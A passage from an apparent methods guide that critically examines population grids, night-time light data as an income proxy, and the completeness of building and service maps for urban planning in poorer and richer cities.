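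Other researchers have used the overlay method with WorldPop in eight cities on three continents and compared the results with published counts. In *Geospatial micro-estimates of slum populations in 129 Global South countries*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) cite that work as evidence that combining slum outlines with a population grid can underestimate the slum population.

### A simulated city with a known population

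In a real city, a grid's errors are hard to separate from those in the census and the field counts. Thomson and colleagues avoided this problem by placing about 98,000 synthetic households on buildings traced from satellite images of Khomas, the Namibian region around the capital, Windhoek. They made 16 versions of a census, combining four ages, from current to 15 years old, with four levels of undercount. The most severe level left out 60% of slum households and 10% of the others. For each version, they made one WorldPop-style grid from totals for 10 constituencies and another from totals for 922 small enumeration areas.

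Even with a perfect, current census, estimates for 300-metre squares in slums were on average 498 people too low when the census totals were for constituencies and 353 too low when they were for enumeration areas. In other urban squares, the average shortfalls were 165 with constituency totals and 187 with enumeration-area totals. The age and undercount of the census made little difference to the typical size of the errors. The researchers mainly blamed averaging densities over areas much larger than the squares, as in the Creekside example.

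The exact sizes of the errors in the simulation are doubtful. The method preserves the total of each enumeration area, which has about 106 households on average. A square kilometre of dense housing contains many whole enumeration areas, so most of the errors should cancel out at that scale. Instead, the published shortfall grows to 4,453 people per slum square. Slum, non-slum and rural squares all come out too low, even though the grid puts only about 0.2% of the population on empty land, which is hard to reconcile with a method that preserves totals. The simulation is better evidence that grids underestimate dense settlements than of the size of the shortfall, and its figures are not suitable as correction factors.

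The newer assessment by Thomson, Mahmoud and colleagues can be used to repeat the test on real settlements with later grids. Their note links to cleaned versions of the residents' profiles and to the analysis code, and lists city-wide slum boundaries for Dhaka, Accra, Mumbai, Hyderabad, Nairobi and Lagos. The same caution about the residents' counts applies.

### A slum population map that rests on a grid

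Li and colleagues estimated slum populations without using slum outlines. They trained a model on Demographic and Health Surveys of more than a million households in 53 countries. The model uses satellite images and night-time lights to predict the share of households living in slum conditions in each 6.72 km square. They then multiplied that share by the square's GHS-POP population, which gave a total of just over 0.80 billion people living in slum conditions across 129 countries in 2018.

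Using such large squares removes the most damaging error in Creekside. One square covers about 45 km², enough to include both neighbourhoods, so it doesn't matter which of them the grid puts people in. If the model correctly predicted that half the households live in slum conditions, the estimate would be half of 102,000, or 51,000, and the only remaining error would be the undercount. But large squares show less detail. All of Nairobi fits in about 16 of them, and the researchers say the data aren't suitable for planning infrastructure within a city.

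Li and colleagues define slum residents as people who lack at least one of adequate housing, water and sanitation, or energy, but their indicator of the slum share averages the rates at which households lack each of these. Suppose 30% of households lack only adequate housing, another 30% lack only water and sanitation, and another 30% lack only energy. The indicator would be 30%, although 90% of households meet the definition. The estimates would therefore be too low wherever different households lack different things.

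In countries left out of its training data, the model explained a median of 85% of the variation in survey shares. That figure doesn't measure the accuracy of the population numbers, which depend on GHS-POP.

### Do grids leave out half of the world's villagers?

Since 2025, researchers have argued about how many villagers population grids omit. This matters for cities too, because a top-down grid that leaves people out of a village places them elsewhere in the same census area, often in the nearest town.

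Láng-Ritter, Keskinen and Tenkanen (2025), in *Global gridded population datasets systematically underrepresent rural population*, used dams as their source of reference data. Before a reservoir fills, the authorities usually survey the people who have to move. The researchers took 307 reservoirs in 35 countries, laid each outline over grids for a year five to nine years before the dam's completion, and added up the people inside. The outlines covered on average 18.8% less land than the dam authorities reported, so the researchers multiplied each sum by 1.23 to compensate. They then calculated one overall bias for each grid:

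bias = (sum of grid figures − sum of reported figures) / sum of reported figures

The bias was −53% for WorldPop, −65% for GPW, −67% for GRUMP (an older grid), −68% for LandScan and −84% for GHS-POP. The researchers concluded that even the best grid underestimates rural population by half and suggested that incomplete censuses were the likely root cause. Láng-Ritter told ScienceAlert that thousands of studies had used these grids.

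Koebe, Letouzé and colleagues (2026), in *Billions uncounted?*, point out that the finding, taken literally, would mean that 1 to 2.6 billion people are missing from the world's population figures. They raise several objections of varying strength.

One problem is that residents may leave long before a reservoir is finished. The Brombachsee reservoir in Germany took almost 30 years from inception to completion, and the authorities bought the settlements soon after the start. The residents had already gone by the year of the grid, so a correct grid would appear to undercount them. Láng-Ritter, Keskinen and Tenkanen (2025) report in their supplementary information that using grids from 10 to 14 years before completion gave similar results, except that LandScan's bias shrank to −42%. This check covers shorter delays but not a wait of three decades, and nobody has established how many of the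 307 projects took that long.

Koebe and colleagues also object to calculating percentage errors from very small populations. Only about 13 people still lived at another German site, so a grid estimate of seven or eight gives a large percentage error. This is a good reason to ignore the national figures for countries with a few small sites. It barely affects the headline results, because they pool the people from all sites before dividing, which gives a site with 13 people little weight.

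Pooling has the opposite weakness, because one reservoir accounts for a quarter of the people in the sample. It had 900,000 people, out of about 3.6 million across all sites, while the average site had about 11,800.

Of the 307 sites, 203 are in China. Without them, GRUMP's bias shrinks from −67% to −12%, while WorldPop's widens from −53% to −71%. According to Láng-Ritter and colleagues, a few large Chinese reservoirs account for the change in GRUMP, and WorldPop had estimated the population at the largest one very accurately. All five grids still underestimate population without China, but their ranking changes, so the recommendation to prefer WorldPop in rural areas is weakly supported.

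The most serious objection comes from people who make the grids. In their reply to the dam study, Uhl, Thomson and colleagues (2026) explain that most grids treat lakes and rivers as permanent. If a valley flooded in 2008, a grid for 2000 that relies on a recent water layer shows a lake there and moves the villagers to nearby squares. Many grids also have no record of buildings that have since been demolished or flooded. The method is therefore bound to fail at reservoirs, and its errors there are weak evidence about its accuracy for villages on dry land. Uhl and colleagues estimate that such misplacement affects less than 2% of the world's rural population. They have a stake in the outcome, but they know how the grids work, and the mechanism is easy to verify in the water layers.

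WorldPop adds that the differences between datasets largely disappear when the analysis extends five kilometres beyond the reservoirs. This agreement is limited evidence that the grids are accurate, because grids that share the same census figures will tend to agree over larger areas whether or not those figures are right. Showing that the grids had included everyone would require an independent count of the people in the wider area.

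The dam study shows that grids have far too few people inside these reservoirs, which the critics accept. It doesn't show that censuses miss half of all villagers, because the test can't distinguish a person the census never counted from one the grid put in the wrong place. There is good evidence that misplacement is part of the problem. A grid whose settlement layer misses villages has to put their residents in towns. *Mapping the world population one building at a time* (2017), which introduced HRSL, compared settlement layers in a rural test area. The layer then used for GHS-POP detected 4% of the settlement there, and HRSL's detected 84%.

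Both sides also have little recent data. WorldPop's bias shrank from about −80% for 2000 to −32% for 2010, which Koebe and colleagues cite as a sign that the problem is historical. But the dam study's supplementary table lists only six sites for 2010 and none for later years.

Saying that grids misplace people rather than leave them out only partly defends using them for planning. If a grid moves a village's 1,000 residents to the town next door, the national total is right but the village still gets no clinic. The critics' argument supports using grids for countries and large regions, but not for a single village or a neighbourhood such as Creekside.

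### City centres and outskirts

Census counts for small areas give a cleaner test of placement. *Scaling and Population Loss in Mexican Urban Centres* compares GHS-POP with the census in every tract of 69 Mexican metropolitan areas. Since the census is the reference, the test mostly measures how well the grid divides people among tracts.

On average, the grid was wrong by 472 people per tract, or 54% of the tract's census population. Tracts with few residents probably inflate the percentage, but the grid is clearly biased towards city centres, and its relative errors were almost twice as large near the edge as in the centre.

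The paper suggests that settlement patterns at the urban edge are hard to distinguish by satellite. The weighting rule may also contribute, because buildings usually remain when people leave, and central areas of these cities lost 2.5 million residents between 1990 and 2020. A grid that follows building volume would keep placing residents in half-empty centres and have fewer left for crowded new housing further out. Someone using GHS-POP to measure urban growth over time could therefore miss much of the move outward.

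Anyone with census counts for small areas can run the same test by adding up the grid's population in each area, comparing it with the census count, and seeing whether the errors differ between formal and informal neighbourhoods. Without such counts, a rough check is to divide the grid's population by the number of dwellings visible in a recent aerial image. If Creekside has 12,000 dwellings, the grid's figure of 14,571 implies 1.2 people in each. A few dozen household interviews would show that the real average is closer to five.

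## Checking what night-time lights say about income

Analysts use night-time lights to build population grids, and also as a proxy for income or economic output where neither has been measured. They assume that richer places have more street lamps, shops and factories. Lights help in comparing the regions of a country, but are much less useful for comparing neighbourhoods within a city. In American cities, disadvantaged neighbourhoods tend to be brighter than prosperous ones.

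### What the satellites record

Much of the economic research uses light maps for 1992 to 2013 from the Defense Meteorological Satellite Program (DMSP), a series of American weather satellites. Engineers designed its sensors to observe clouds, and *Better Night Lights Data, For Longer* (Gibson, 2020) explains how this distorts measurements of light on the ground.

The DMSP maps record light as a whole number from 0 to 63, and anything brighter also gets 63. On the 2013 map, 77% of London's pixels have a value of 63, and Heathrow airport looks no brighter than the suburbs around it.

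The sensor also blurs light. The published pixels are less than 1 km wide, but each value includes light from at least 25 km². Witney and Wantage, two small towns near Oxford, appear five to six times larger than their real lit area. In a poor city, an unlit settlement beside a bright centre would look better off than it is because of the centre's light. DMSP data understate inequality because the ceiling lowers readings for the brightest places and blurring raises them for dark ones. Across almost 300 European regions, Gibson's inequality index was less than half as large with DMSP data as with data from the newer sensor.

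That newer sensor is the Visible Infrared Imaging Radiometer Suite (VIIRS), which has supplied data since April 2012. Each reading covers about 0.55 km², and the sensor has no comparable ceiling. Brightness is measured in nanowatts per square centimetre per steradian, shortened here to nW. Heathrow reaches 499 nW and the brightest parts of Oxford about 160. The satellite passes over at around 1.30 a.m., so it mostly records lamps that stay on all night, such as those in streets, ports and factories, and misses homes where the lights are already off.

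VIIRS is less reliable at the dim end of the scale, where faint lamps are hard to tell from background noise. In *Place-Based Policy from Space*, Caravaggio, Di Renzo and Sonzogno (2026) show that this background rose in 2017 after a change in data processing. If pixels above 0.25 nW count as lit, the share of Italian municipalities with every pixel lit rises from 61% in 2015 to 99% in 2017. They recommend a threshold of 1 nW, which stays above the background in every year. But higher thresholds miss real settlements. At 5 nW, about a quarter of the remote Italian municipalities that received development money have no lit pixels. An analyst who sees a poor district "light up" between 2016 and 2017 should check the threshold before attributing the change to economic growth.

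Unlit pixels are also hard to interpret. *Illuminating the Global South* (Chiovelli, Michalopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports that 96.8% of Africa's DMSP pixels were unlit in 2012. Much of that land is empty, but a village without electric light has the same value as a desert, so the data can't be used to rank unlit villages by income.

### What makes a place bright

The brightest spots in Oxford at night are a car factory and the main shopping streets. In London they include the airport and the financial districts, while Hyde Park is almost black. The bright places are where people work, shop and travel, which can be far from where high earners live. Caravaggio and colleagues cite Swedish research in which light correlated strongly with population density and the number of businesses but only weakly with wages.

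In poorer countries, light also shows where the electricity network reaches. Chiovelli and colleagues matched 139 household surveys from 34 African countries to squares about 28 km wide. Average household wealth was about one standard deviation higher in lit squares than in unlit ones, and schooling and access to electricity were more than half a standard deviation higher. The wealth index counts access to services as well as possessions, so electrification itself accounts for part of this relation. If a council installs lamps in a settlement but residents' incomes don't change, a model that treats light as income will still estimate that they became richer. High-mast floodlights like those in Khayelitsha could cause the same error by making a poor township bright from above while its lanes remain dark.

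### From light to economic activity

Analysts usually assume a log-linear relation, in which a given percentage difference in light goes with a constant percentage difference in economic activity:

log(activity per km²) = α + β × log(light per km²) + γ × log(area)

The slope β is the elasticity, the percentage difference in activity that goes with a 1% difference in light. A district twice as bright as another has twice the activity if the elasticity is 1, and 2^0.5 ≈ 1.41 times the activity if it is 0.5. The constant α converts light into money, and γ adjusts for differences in the size of districts.

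Published elasticities vary widely. *Aggregation Bias in Proxy Measurement* (Fiaschi, Parenti and Ricci, 2026) attributes part of this variation to two effects that affect the estimated slope differently.

One effect arises because economic activity produces light, while analysts use light to predict activity. Some places are bright for reasons unrelated to their total output, such as a floodlit port, and others have output that produces little light. The very brightest places therefore tend to have less activity than their light suggests, and the very darkest tend to have more, which flattens the slope. For single locations,

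estimated slope = true elasticity × V / (V + N)

where V is the variance of log activity and N is the variance of the noise in the relation. If the true elasticity is 1 and the noise variance is a quarter of V, the slope is 0.8. If they are equal, it is 0.5.

The other effect comes from adding pixels together. Suppose the true elasticity is 0.5, so a pixel with four times the light has twice the activity. Now compare a district made of one pixel with a district made of four identical ones. The larger district has four times the light and four times the activity, which is a slope of 1. Real districts differ both in the number of their lit pixels and in how bright those pixels are, so a slope fitted to district totals usually falls somewhere between the true elasticity and 1. Grouping also averages out noise, which weakens the flattening. Fiaschi and colleagues combine the two effects in an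 approximation:

estimated slope ≈ μ − μκ + (1 − μ)(δ − μρ/2)

Here μ is the elasticity for single pixels, and κ measures how much of the variation in light is noise. δ measures how quickly the number of lit pixels rises with a district's total light, and ρ measures how quickly the unevenness of light within the district rises with that total. When μ is 1, the last term is zero and grouping adds no distortion. In simulations with a true elasticity of 0.7 and little noise, the slope rose from 0.69 for single locations to 0.98 for the largest groups. Dividing activity and light by land area and including the area term, as in the regression above, removes much of this distortion, but not the flattening caused by noise.

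A slope near 1 for provinces is therefore weak evidence that light tracks activity one-for-one in smaller places. An analyst also cannot safely calculate the pixel elasticity from the provincial slope, because the noise is unknown. If the noise is assumed to be zero, the Indonesian data imply a pixel elasticity of 0.70 when calculated from districts and 0.91 when calculated from provinces, although the pixels are the same.

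### Results from five countries

Fiaschi and colleagues compared VIIRS light with official figures for 2012–2019 on taxable income in Italian municipalities and GDP elsewhere. They held out groups of places, fitted their model to the rest, and compared its predictions with those of a model that used only each place's land area and the year. The last two columns give the share of variation in log activity per km² that each model explained in the held-out places.

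| Country | Smallest units | Slope | Extra activity when light doubles | Explained without lights | Explained with lights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 7,802 municipalities | 1.01 | 101% | 16% | 85% |
| United States | 3,014 counties | 0.96 | 95% | 19% | 89% |
| Brazil | 5,570 municipalities | 0.87 | 83% | 32% | 87% |
| Indonesia | 487 districts | 0.61 | 53% | 67% | 91% |
| Kenya | 47 counties | 0.46 | 38% | 85% | 95% |

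Light tracked economic activity almost one-for-one in Italy and the United States, and slightly less closely in Brazil. In Indonesia and Kenya, differences in light were much larger than differences in activity. Farming, informal trade and work in places without electricity produce little light. The official accounts in Indonesia and Kenya may also be less reliable, in which case some of the gap would come from errors in the reference data.

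Most of Kenya's 95%, the best-looking result in the table, comes from land area, probably because small counties such as Nairobi and Mombasa are also the most densely developed. Lights still explained about two-thirds of the variation that remained after accounting for area and year. They are therefore informative in Kenya, as long as the slope is estimated from Kenyan data.

Indonesia also shows the effect of grouping areas into larger units. The slope rises from 0.61 for districts to 0.82 for provinces, and it moved toward 1 when the researchers merged districts at random. Brazil fits the theory less well. Its slope rises from 0.87 for municipalities to 1.13 for states, but grouping should only pull it toward 1, so something else must differ between the two scales.

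In all five countries, prediction errors were widest in the dimmest places. The theory assumes that the noise is unrelated to activity, and the researchers call this assumption their main limitation. If lights systematically miss the work of poorer people, the noise depends on what the analyst wants to measure.

For city planning, the size of the units is a serious limitation. Even the Italian municipalities average 38 km², five times the built-up land of Hillside and Creekside together, and the Kenyan counties average about 12,600 km², so these results don't establish that lights can rank neighbourhoods. Moving a model to smaller units is risky even in a rich country. A model fitted to American states and then applied to counties was off by an average factor of almost five, although it still captured the differences between counties well. A model built this way needs some local economic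 data to set the overall level of its predictions.

### A rich-country slope in a dim district

Fiaschi and colleagues offer a single rule for Brazil, Italy and the United States, and warn against applying it unadjusted to poor or dimly lit places. An invented country with Kenya's slope of 0.46 and two districts of equal area illustrates the problem. The central district has 10 nW of light and US$50 million of activity per km², and the outlying district has 1 nW of light. An analyst knows the central district's activity and uses lights to estimate activity in the outlying district.

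With a slope of 1, a tenth of the light implies a tenth of the activity, or US$5 million per km². The correct slope gives 50 × 0.1^0.46, or about US$17.3 million per km², so the borrowed slope underestimates the district's activity by 71%. If the government divided a transport budget between the districts in proportion to estimated activity, using the borrowed slope would give the outlying one 9% of the money instead of 26%.

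A poverty programme would make the opposite mistake. If the two districts had equal populations, the outlying one would look ten times poorer per person when it is about three times poorer, so the programme would move too much money away from poor people in the centre.

The error also changes direction when the borrowed slope is used to estimate growth. If light in the outlying district doubled, the estimate would be that its economy had doubled, when the true increase was 38%.

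### Where disadvantaged neighbourhoods are brighter

Changing the slope doesn't help if the relationship between brightness and income is reversed. In much of Africa, dark places tend to be poor, but Xiao, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial light at night and social vulnerability*, found the reverse pattern across 71,651 American census tracts.

Each tract's average VIIRS brightness over 2012–2019 was compared with the Social Vulnerability Index, which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses to identify communities that may need help in a disaster. The index combines measures of poverty, education, disability, minority status, English ability, housing and transport. The median tract in the most vulnerable fifth had a brightness of 35.2 nW, compared with 10.6 nW in the least vulnerable fifth.

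Vulnerable tracts are often more densely populated, which could explain why they are brighter at night. The researchers adjusted for population density, state and ten categories of place from metropolitan core to rural area, and allowed for differences between counties. The most vulnerable fifth of tracts was still 2.46 times as bright as the least vulnerable fifth.

Of the index's four parts, minority status and language had the strongest relation with night-time light. Its log coefficient between the highest and lowest fifths was 1.10, which corresponds to about three times the brightness, although the paper converts it to 2.72. Socioeconomic disadvantage, which covers poverty, unemployment, income and education, was also associated with more light when the model included all four parts.

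The pattern appeared mainly in metropolitan cores and rural areas. An earlier American study, which Xiao and colleagues summarise, found more light where residents belonged to racial and ethnic minorities and where more households rented. It also found a curved relation between light and median household income, so reversing the sign of the slope wouldn't be enough to predict income.

The tract comparison doesn't show why disadvantaged neighbourhoods are brighter. Cheap housing may be more common near motorways, warehouses and all-night shops, while expensive suburbs often have large plots and few street lamps. Whatever the cause, a model trained in other countries to associate darkness with poverty would overestimate income in many minority neighbourhoods. A programme aimed at areas with low predicted income could miss them. Training the model inside an American city might correct the direction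 of the relationship between brightness and income, but brightness could then act partly as a proxy for race.

Combining data from several cities can hide the reversal. Suppose one city has neighbourhoods with 5 and 10 nW of light and average incomes of US$12,000 and US$8,000. A richer city has neighbourhoods with 30 and 60 nW and incomes of US$50,000 and US$35,000. Brightness and income are positively correlated across the four neighbourhoods, yet in each city the brighter neighbourhood is poorer. An analyst can detect this by subtracting each city's average brightness and income from its neighbourhoods' values and checking whether the relation keeps the same sign.

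### Mapping inequality with lights

The main argument for using night-time lights is that they cover the whole world and don't depend on a statistical office. Governments can publish inflated growth figures, and some countries have no regional accounts, but VIIRS measures light in those countries the same way it does in Italy.

*Global inequality remotely sensed* (Mirza et al., 2021) uses night-time lights to map inequality. It divides the light in each small square of land by the number of people living there, then calculates a Gini coefficient, which is 0 when light per person is equal everywhere and approaches 1 as a few places account for nearly all of it. Richer and poorer households tend to live in different neighbourhoods, so unequal light may indicate unequal income. The coefficients correlate with conventional estimates of income inequality between countries and between American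 states. The paper presents its maps as a check on those estimates and as a substitute where none exist.

The evidence is weaker for smaller areas. Pérez-Sindín and colleagues (2025), in *Can nighttime lights serve as a proxy for economic inequality*, tested the method on Spanish municipalities. Caravaggio and colleagues report that the light-based Gini coefficients correlated only modestly with income-based ones across municipalities, though the two moved together over time. Researchers are still applying the method inside cities. *Economic inequality and crime across cities in India* (2025) calculates light-based inequality from 1 km squares in 49 cities. *A Satellite Imagery Dataset for Long-Term Sustainable Development in United States Cities* (2023) calculates it for cities and for census block groups, which usually have 600 to 3,000 residents.

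Block groups can be too small for measuring inequality from night-time lights. A block group with 1,500 residents in a district of 6,000 people per km² covers 0.25 km², about the size of a single published VIIRS pixel. A Gini coefficient calculated from one pixel is always 0, so the block group would appear perfectly equal whatever its residents earned.

A planner also can't use a Gini coefficient to tell which neighbourhoods are poor. The coefficient would be the same for a city with bright rich areas and dark poor ones as for a city with the reverse, if the amounts of light per person matched.

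Errors in population grids also distort light per person. If a grid includes only a quarter of Creekside's residents, light per person there appears to be four times its true value. The Indian study uses LandScan's population estimates, which average day and night, so it doesn't measure light per resident.

### A longer and cleaner series

Chiovelli and colleagues address some faults in the older data with an adjusted global series for 1992–2023. They replace DMSP values near the ceiling with estimates based on a few years of uncapped readings. To reduce blurring, they estimate the light spilling over from nearby pixels and subtract it. They then train a model on data from 2013, when both sensors were operating, to convert later VIIRS data into the DMSP format.

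The adjustments make little difference for countries or large regions, where errors average out, but they matter for small places. Across more than 60,000 Indonesian villages, public services appeared to get worse as villages became brighter in the unadjusted data. In the adjusted data, brighter villages had better services, as expected. In comparisons between Indian towns, however, the unadjusted series was more strongly related to development.

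The researchers treat a stronger relation as a sign of less measurement error. This is often reasonable, but Gibson points out that errors dimming bright places and brightening dark ones can exaggerate a relation as well as weaken it. The Indonesian reversal is more persuasive than a slightly larger coefficient because a negative relation between light and services is implausible.

Even the adjusted series is more useful for comparing places than for tracking change. Household wealth rose by only about 0.05 standard deviations in African squares that became lit. An analyst who used the wealth gap between lit and unlit squares at a single point in time to predict the benefits of electrification would overestimate them about 20-fold.

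The conversion from VIIRS adds its own errors. In a test on 2013 data, the converted map showed light in 95% of the pixels that were lit in the adjusted DMSP map, but 42% of the pixels lit in the converted map were dark in the DMSP map. A study that needs data from the 1990s may have to accept these errors. For a study of one city since 2013, the original VIIRS data are better because the conversion discards their finer resolution.

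## Checking which buildings and services are missing from maps

Building maps are detailed enough to tell one neighbourhood from the next, while night-time lights are too coarse. The UN refugee agency has used Google's building map to choose households for surveys, according to Google Research's *Open Buildings*. Residents whose buildings are missing from a map can therefore be left out of a survey, as well as out of their area's count in a population grid. Maps of clinics, shops and bus stops have gaps too, and these are harder to notice.

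### How people and software map buildings

OpenStreetMap is a free map of the world that volunteers have edited since 2004. They outline roofs and add tags such as "amenity=restaurant". Vargas-Muñoz, Srivastava and colleagues (2020), in *OpenStreetMap*, note that coverage and quality depend on how many volunteers work in a region and how skilled they are. Many trace roofs from satellite images without visiting the area. In a crowded settlement, a volunteer may draw one outline around a row of shacks because the gaps between them are hard to see.

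Google, Microsoft and others use image-recognition software to map buildings. *Global Building Area Estimation Products* (Lahrichi, Allabadi and colleagues, 2026) describes how this was done for one dataset, the Global Building Atlas. Its producers trained a network to mark each pixel as building or not. A second network cleaned up the result and separated adjacent buildings. Other software then traced the outlines and deleted detections that a land-cover map contradicted.

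The images for that dataset have 3-metre pixels. A shack of 25 square metres, the median dwelling size in the Ugandan refugee settlements, fills about three of them. A one-metre-wide alley is narrower than a pixel, so the roofs on either side tend to merge. Google uses 50-centimetre images for its Open Buildings dataset, in which the same shack fills 100 pixels. Even at that resolution, a roof of rusted metal can look much like the bare earth beside it.

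The choice of training examples can also introduce bias. *GlobalBuildingAtlas* (2025) trained its network on parts of OpenStreetMap that were already nearly complete. This keeps the network from learning to classify unmapped roofs as background, but it probably also leaves fewer examples from neighbourhoods that volunteers neglected.

### Missed, false and merged buildings

Completeness is the share of real buildings that appear on a map. The false share is the share of mapped outlines that match no real building. Suppose part of Creekside has 1,000 buildings and a map shows 700 outlines there, 600 of them correct. Completeness is 600/1,000, or 60%, and the false share is 100/700, or 14%. Dividing 700 by 1,000 would overstate completeness at 70% because it counts the 100 false outlines.

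Missing buildings are harder to count when a map merges several into one outline. Testers often accept a match only if the area that the outline and the building share is at least half of the area they cover together. If one outline surrounds ten adjoining shacks of equal size, this ratio is about 0.1 for each shack. The test then records ten missed buildings and one false one, although completeness measured by area would be 100%. Merging therefore matters mainly to users who need the number of buildings.

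Google gives each building outline a confidence score, and researchers often discard outlines that score below 0.7. A higher cut-off removes more false buildings, but also more real ones that are hard to see.

### OpenStreetMap's coverage by level of development

In *A spatio-temporal analysis investigating completeness and inequalities of global urban building data* (2023), Herfort, Lautenbach and colleagues estimated how complete OpenStreetMap's building data was in 13,189 urban centres as of January 2023. They trained a model on official building records and Microsoft's building outlines to predict the building area in each square kilometre, then divided the area mapped in OpenStreetMap by the prediction. Completeness averaged 24% and was below 20% in 9,163 centres, which held 48% of the urban population studied.

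The United Nations' Human Development Index combines life expectancy, schooling and living standards. Sorting the cities by its regional values gives an uneven pattern:

| Human development | Urban centres | Average completeness | Share of map data from humanitarian campaigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2,289 | 28% | 52% |
| Medium | 4,960 | 15% | 30% |
| High | 3,883 | 17% | 16% |
| Very high | 1,967 | 59% | 2% |

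The least developed places are mapped more completely than moderately developed ones, mainly because of humanitarian campaigns since 2015. Chinese law prevents this kind of mapping, which probably lowers the figures for the moderately developed group. A country's income therefore does not reliably predict how complete its map is.

The estimates may be too high where Microsoft's software misses buildings. If the model was trained on data that lacked a fifth of the building area, it would estimate completeness at 50% where the true figure is 40%.

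They are also almost four years old. *GlobalBuildingAtlas* gives a rougher comparison, with 0.45 billion buildings in OpenStreetMap and 2.75 billion in a dataset that merges several sources, a ratio of 16%. The merged dataset includes villages and some false outlines, so the drop from 24% to 16% doesn't mean that OpenStreetMap's coverage got worse.

Differences within a city matter more to a planner. In Abidjan, Herfort and colleagues found large blocks where every building was mapped and whole neighbourhoods that were missing. Las Vegas had a few well-mapped clusters and large blank areas. The researchers published estimates for each square kilometre, but these are less reliable than the city averages, especially in sub-Saharan Africa, where the model explained 67% of the variation in building area between squares.

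### Comparing open datasets in five cities

*Evaluating the Quality of Open Building Datasets for Mapping Urban Inequality* (Okyere, Lu and Brunn, 2025) compares Google's and Microsoft's building outlines with OpenStreetMap's in Accra, Nairobi, Caracas, Berlin and Houston. It counts how many buildings in the Google and Microsoft data have a counterpart in OpenStreetMap, and vice versa, and measures how closely the paired outlines overlap, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical shapes. The table gives the Microsoft results, except for Berlin, where the data combine Microsoft's and Google's outlines.

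| City | Buildings in OpenStreetMap | Buildings in Microsoft's data | OpenStreetMap buildings matched | Microsoft buildings matched | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accra | 292,038 | 1,316,415 | 46% | 11% | 0.56 |
| Caracas | 12,395 | 179,303 | 41% | 3.5% | 0.46 |
| Nairobi | 500,238 | 325,532 | 25% | 41% | 0.52 |
| Berlin | 499,530 | 362,174 | 45% | 63% | 0.68 |
| Houston | 791,895 | 1,363,472 | 89% | 53% | 0.84 |

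Building outlines overlapped more closely in Berlin and Houston, which Okyere and colleagues attribute to the cities' more orderly layout. The shares of matched buildings are harder to interpret because the reference, OpenStreetMap, is incomplete. In Caracas, 96.5% of Microsoft's buildings had no match in OpenStreetMap, but OpenStreetMap had so few buildings there that at most about 7% of Microsoft's could have matched, even if every detection was correct.

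The share of OpenStreetMap buildings that Microsoft also found is a better measure of Microsoft's completeness. By that measure, Microsoft's data is no more complete in Berlin than in Accra, so completeness isn't consistently higher in rich cities than in poor ones. Google found 61% of the OpenStreetMap buildings in Accra, 57% in Caracas and 41% in Nairobi, a higher share than Microsoft found in each of these Global South cities.

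Houston's 89% may be too high because volunteers have copied software-generated building outlines into OpenStreetMap. Heidelberg University's *Absolute and relative number of AI-generated buildings added to OpenStreetMap* reports that three-quarters of these outlines are in five countries, including the United States. Where the outlines came from Microsoft, the comparison is between Microsoft's data and itself.

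The study scores whole cities and, for Accra, a region that includes countryside, with no separate scores for informal settlements. Poor matching in Accra or Caracas could come from software failing in informal areas, as the researchers suggest, but it could equally come from rural buildings or places that volunteers never mapped.

### Where machine-made layers disagree

Comparing machine-made layers with each other avoids relying on volunteers. In *Uncovering large inconsistencies between machine learning derived gridded settlement datasets*, Sekara, Martini and colleagues (2025) compared Google's, Meta's and Microsoft's layers in 44 African countries. They found that the overlap between layers varies greatly between countries and depends considerably on geography and socio-economic conditions.

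Sekara and colleagues' 2024 preprint covered 42 countries and used a settlement layer from GRID3 instead of Microsoft's. They divided the land into squares about 100 metres wide. They measured agreement between two layers as the number of squares that both mark as settled, divided by the number that at least one marks as settled. Agreement averaged 0.43. In Mozambique, it was 0.87 in the capital and 0.12 in Cabo Delgado, the poorest region.

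GRID3 and Google's maps disagree partly because GRID3 draws a boundary around a whole settlement while Google outlines single buildings. Small shifts in position also count as disagreement. Doubling the width of the squares used for the comparison raised agreement in Rwanda from 0.57 to 0.75. In Gabon and Djibouti, large disagreements remained even with squares 3 km wide, which small shifts can't explain.

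The researchers also modelled which squares all three layers agreed on. An increase of one standard deviation in a wealth index multiplied the odds of agreement by 1.57, which would take a square from the average 24% chance to about 33%. But wealth and the other factors predicted agreement only slightly better than guessing, so a map of poverty can't replace a map of the disagreements. Where layers disagree, the comparison doesn't show which one is wrong.

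### Tests against hand-drawn outlines

Two 2026 studies checked building data against outlines that people drew from detailed images. *A Comparative Assessment of Global Building and Settlement Datasets* (Balogun, Gevaert and colleagues, 2026) tested seven datasets in 135 places. Overture Maps, which merges OpenStreetMap with machine-made data, had the best set of outlines. In the median place, it included 93% of the reference buildings, and 28% of its outlines matched none of them. Some of that agreement may be circular, because many reference outlines also came from OpenStreetMap volunteers. Overture scored lower against an independent set of outlines, even though the researchers accepted looser matches in that comparison.

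Another dataset, 3D-GloBFP, had only 45% of the buildings, but its total building area was within 5% of the reference. So a city-wide total can look right even when the map has the wrong buildings. The researchers also dropped every outline smaller than 20 square metres, so their scores don't cover the smallest shacks.

Balogun and colleagues found that settlement layers made of squares did better where buildings were denser, while Lahrichi and colleagues found that most datasets did worse in dense urban areas. These findings seem to conflict largely because the studies measured different things. Balogun and colleagues checked whether each square contained at least 20 square metres of building. Creekside has about 80 dwellings per hectare, so a layer could miss 79 of the dwellings in a 100-metre square there and still pass.

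Lahrichi and colleagues used 1.49 million hand-labelled buildings to compare building area in each square, which is the better test for anyone estimating population. Overture explained 67% of the variation in building area in moderately dense areas but 46% in dense urban ones. The layer behind GHS-POP overestimated building area in Africa by 131%, while Overture's total for Asia was 37% too low. The population densities came from WorldPop, which tends to undercount people in informal settlements, so some crowded settlements may have been placed in a less dense category.

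### Clinics and shops that nobody mapped

A map of every roof doesn't show which building is a clinic. Herfort and colleagues point out that health programmes need to know what buildings are for, but that this information often exists for only a small subset of them. Volunteers abroad can trace every roof in Creekside in a weekend without learning where people buy medicine.

A clinic missing from the map is recorded as zero, just as if there were no clinic, and the effect on a decision depends on the model. A model used to find places without healthcare might recommend a new clinic next door to the existing one. A model that forecasts bus passengers from the number of shops would underestimate demand where shops are unmapped, and the area would get fewer buses. A neighbourhood that relies on minibuses without marked stops may appear to have no public transport.

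### What gaps do to the 15-minute city

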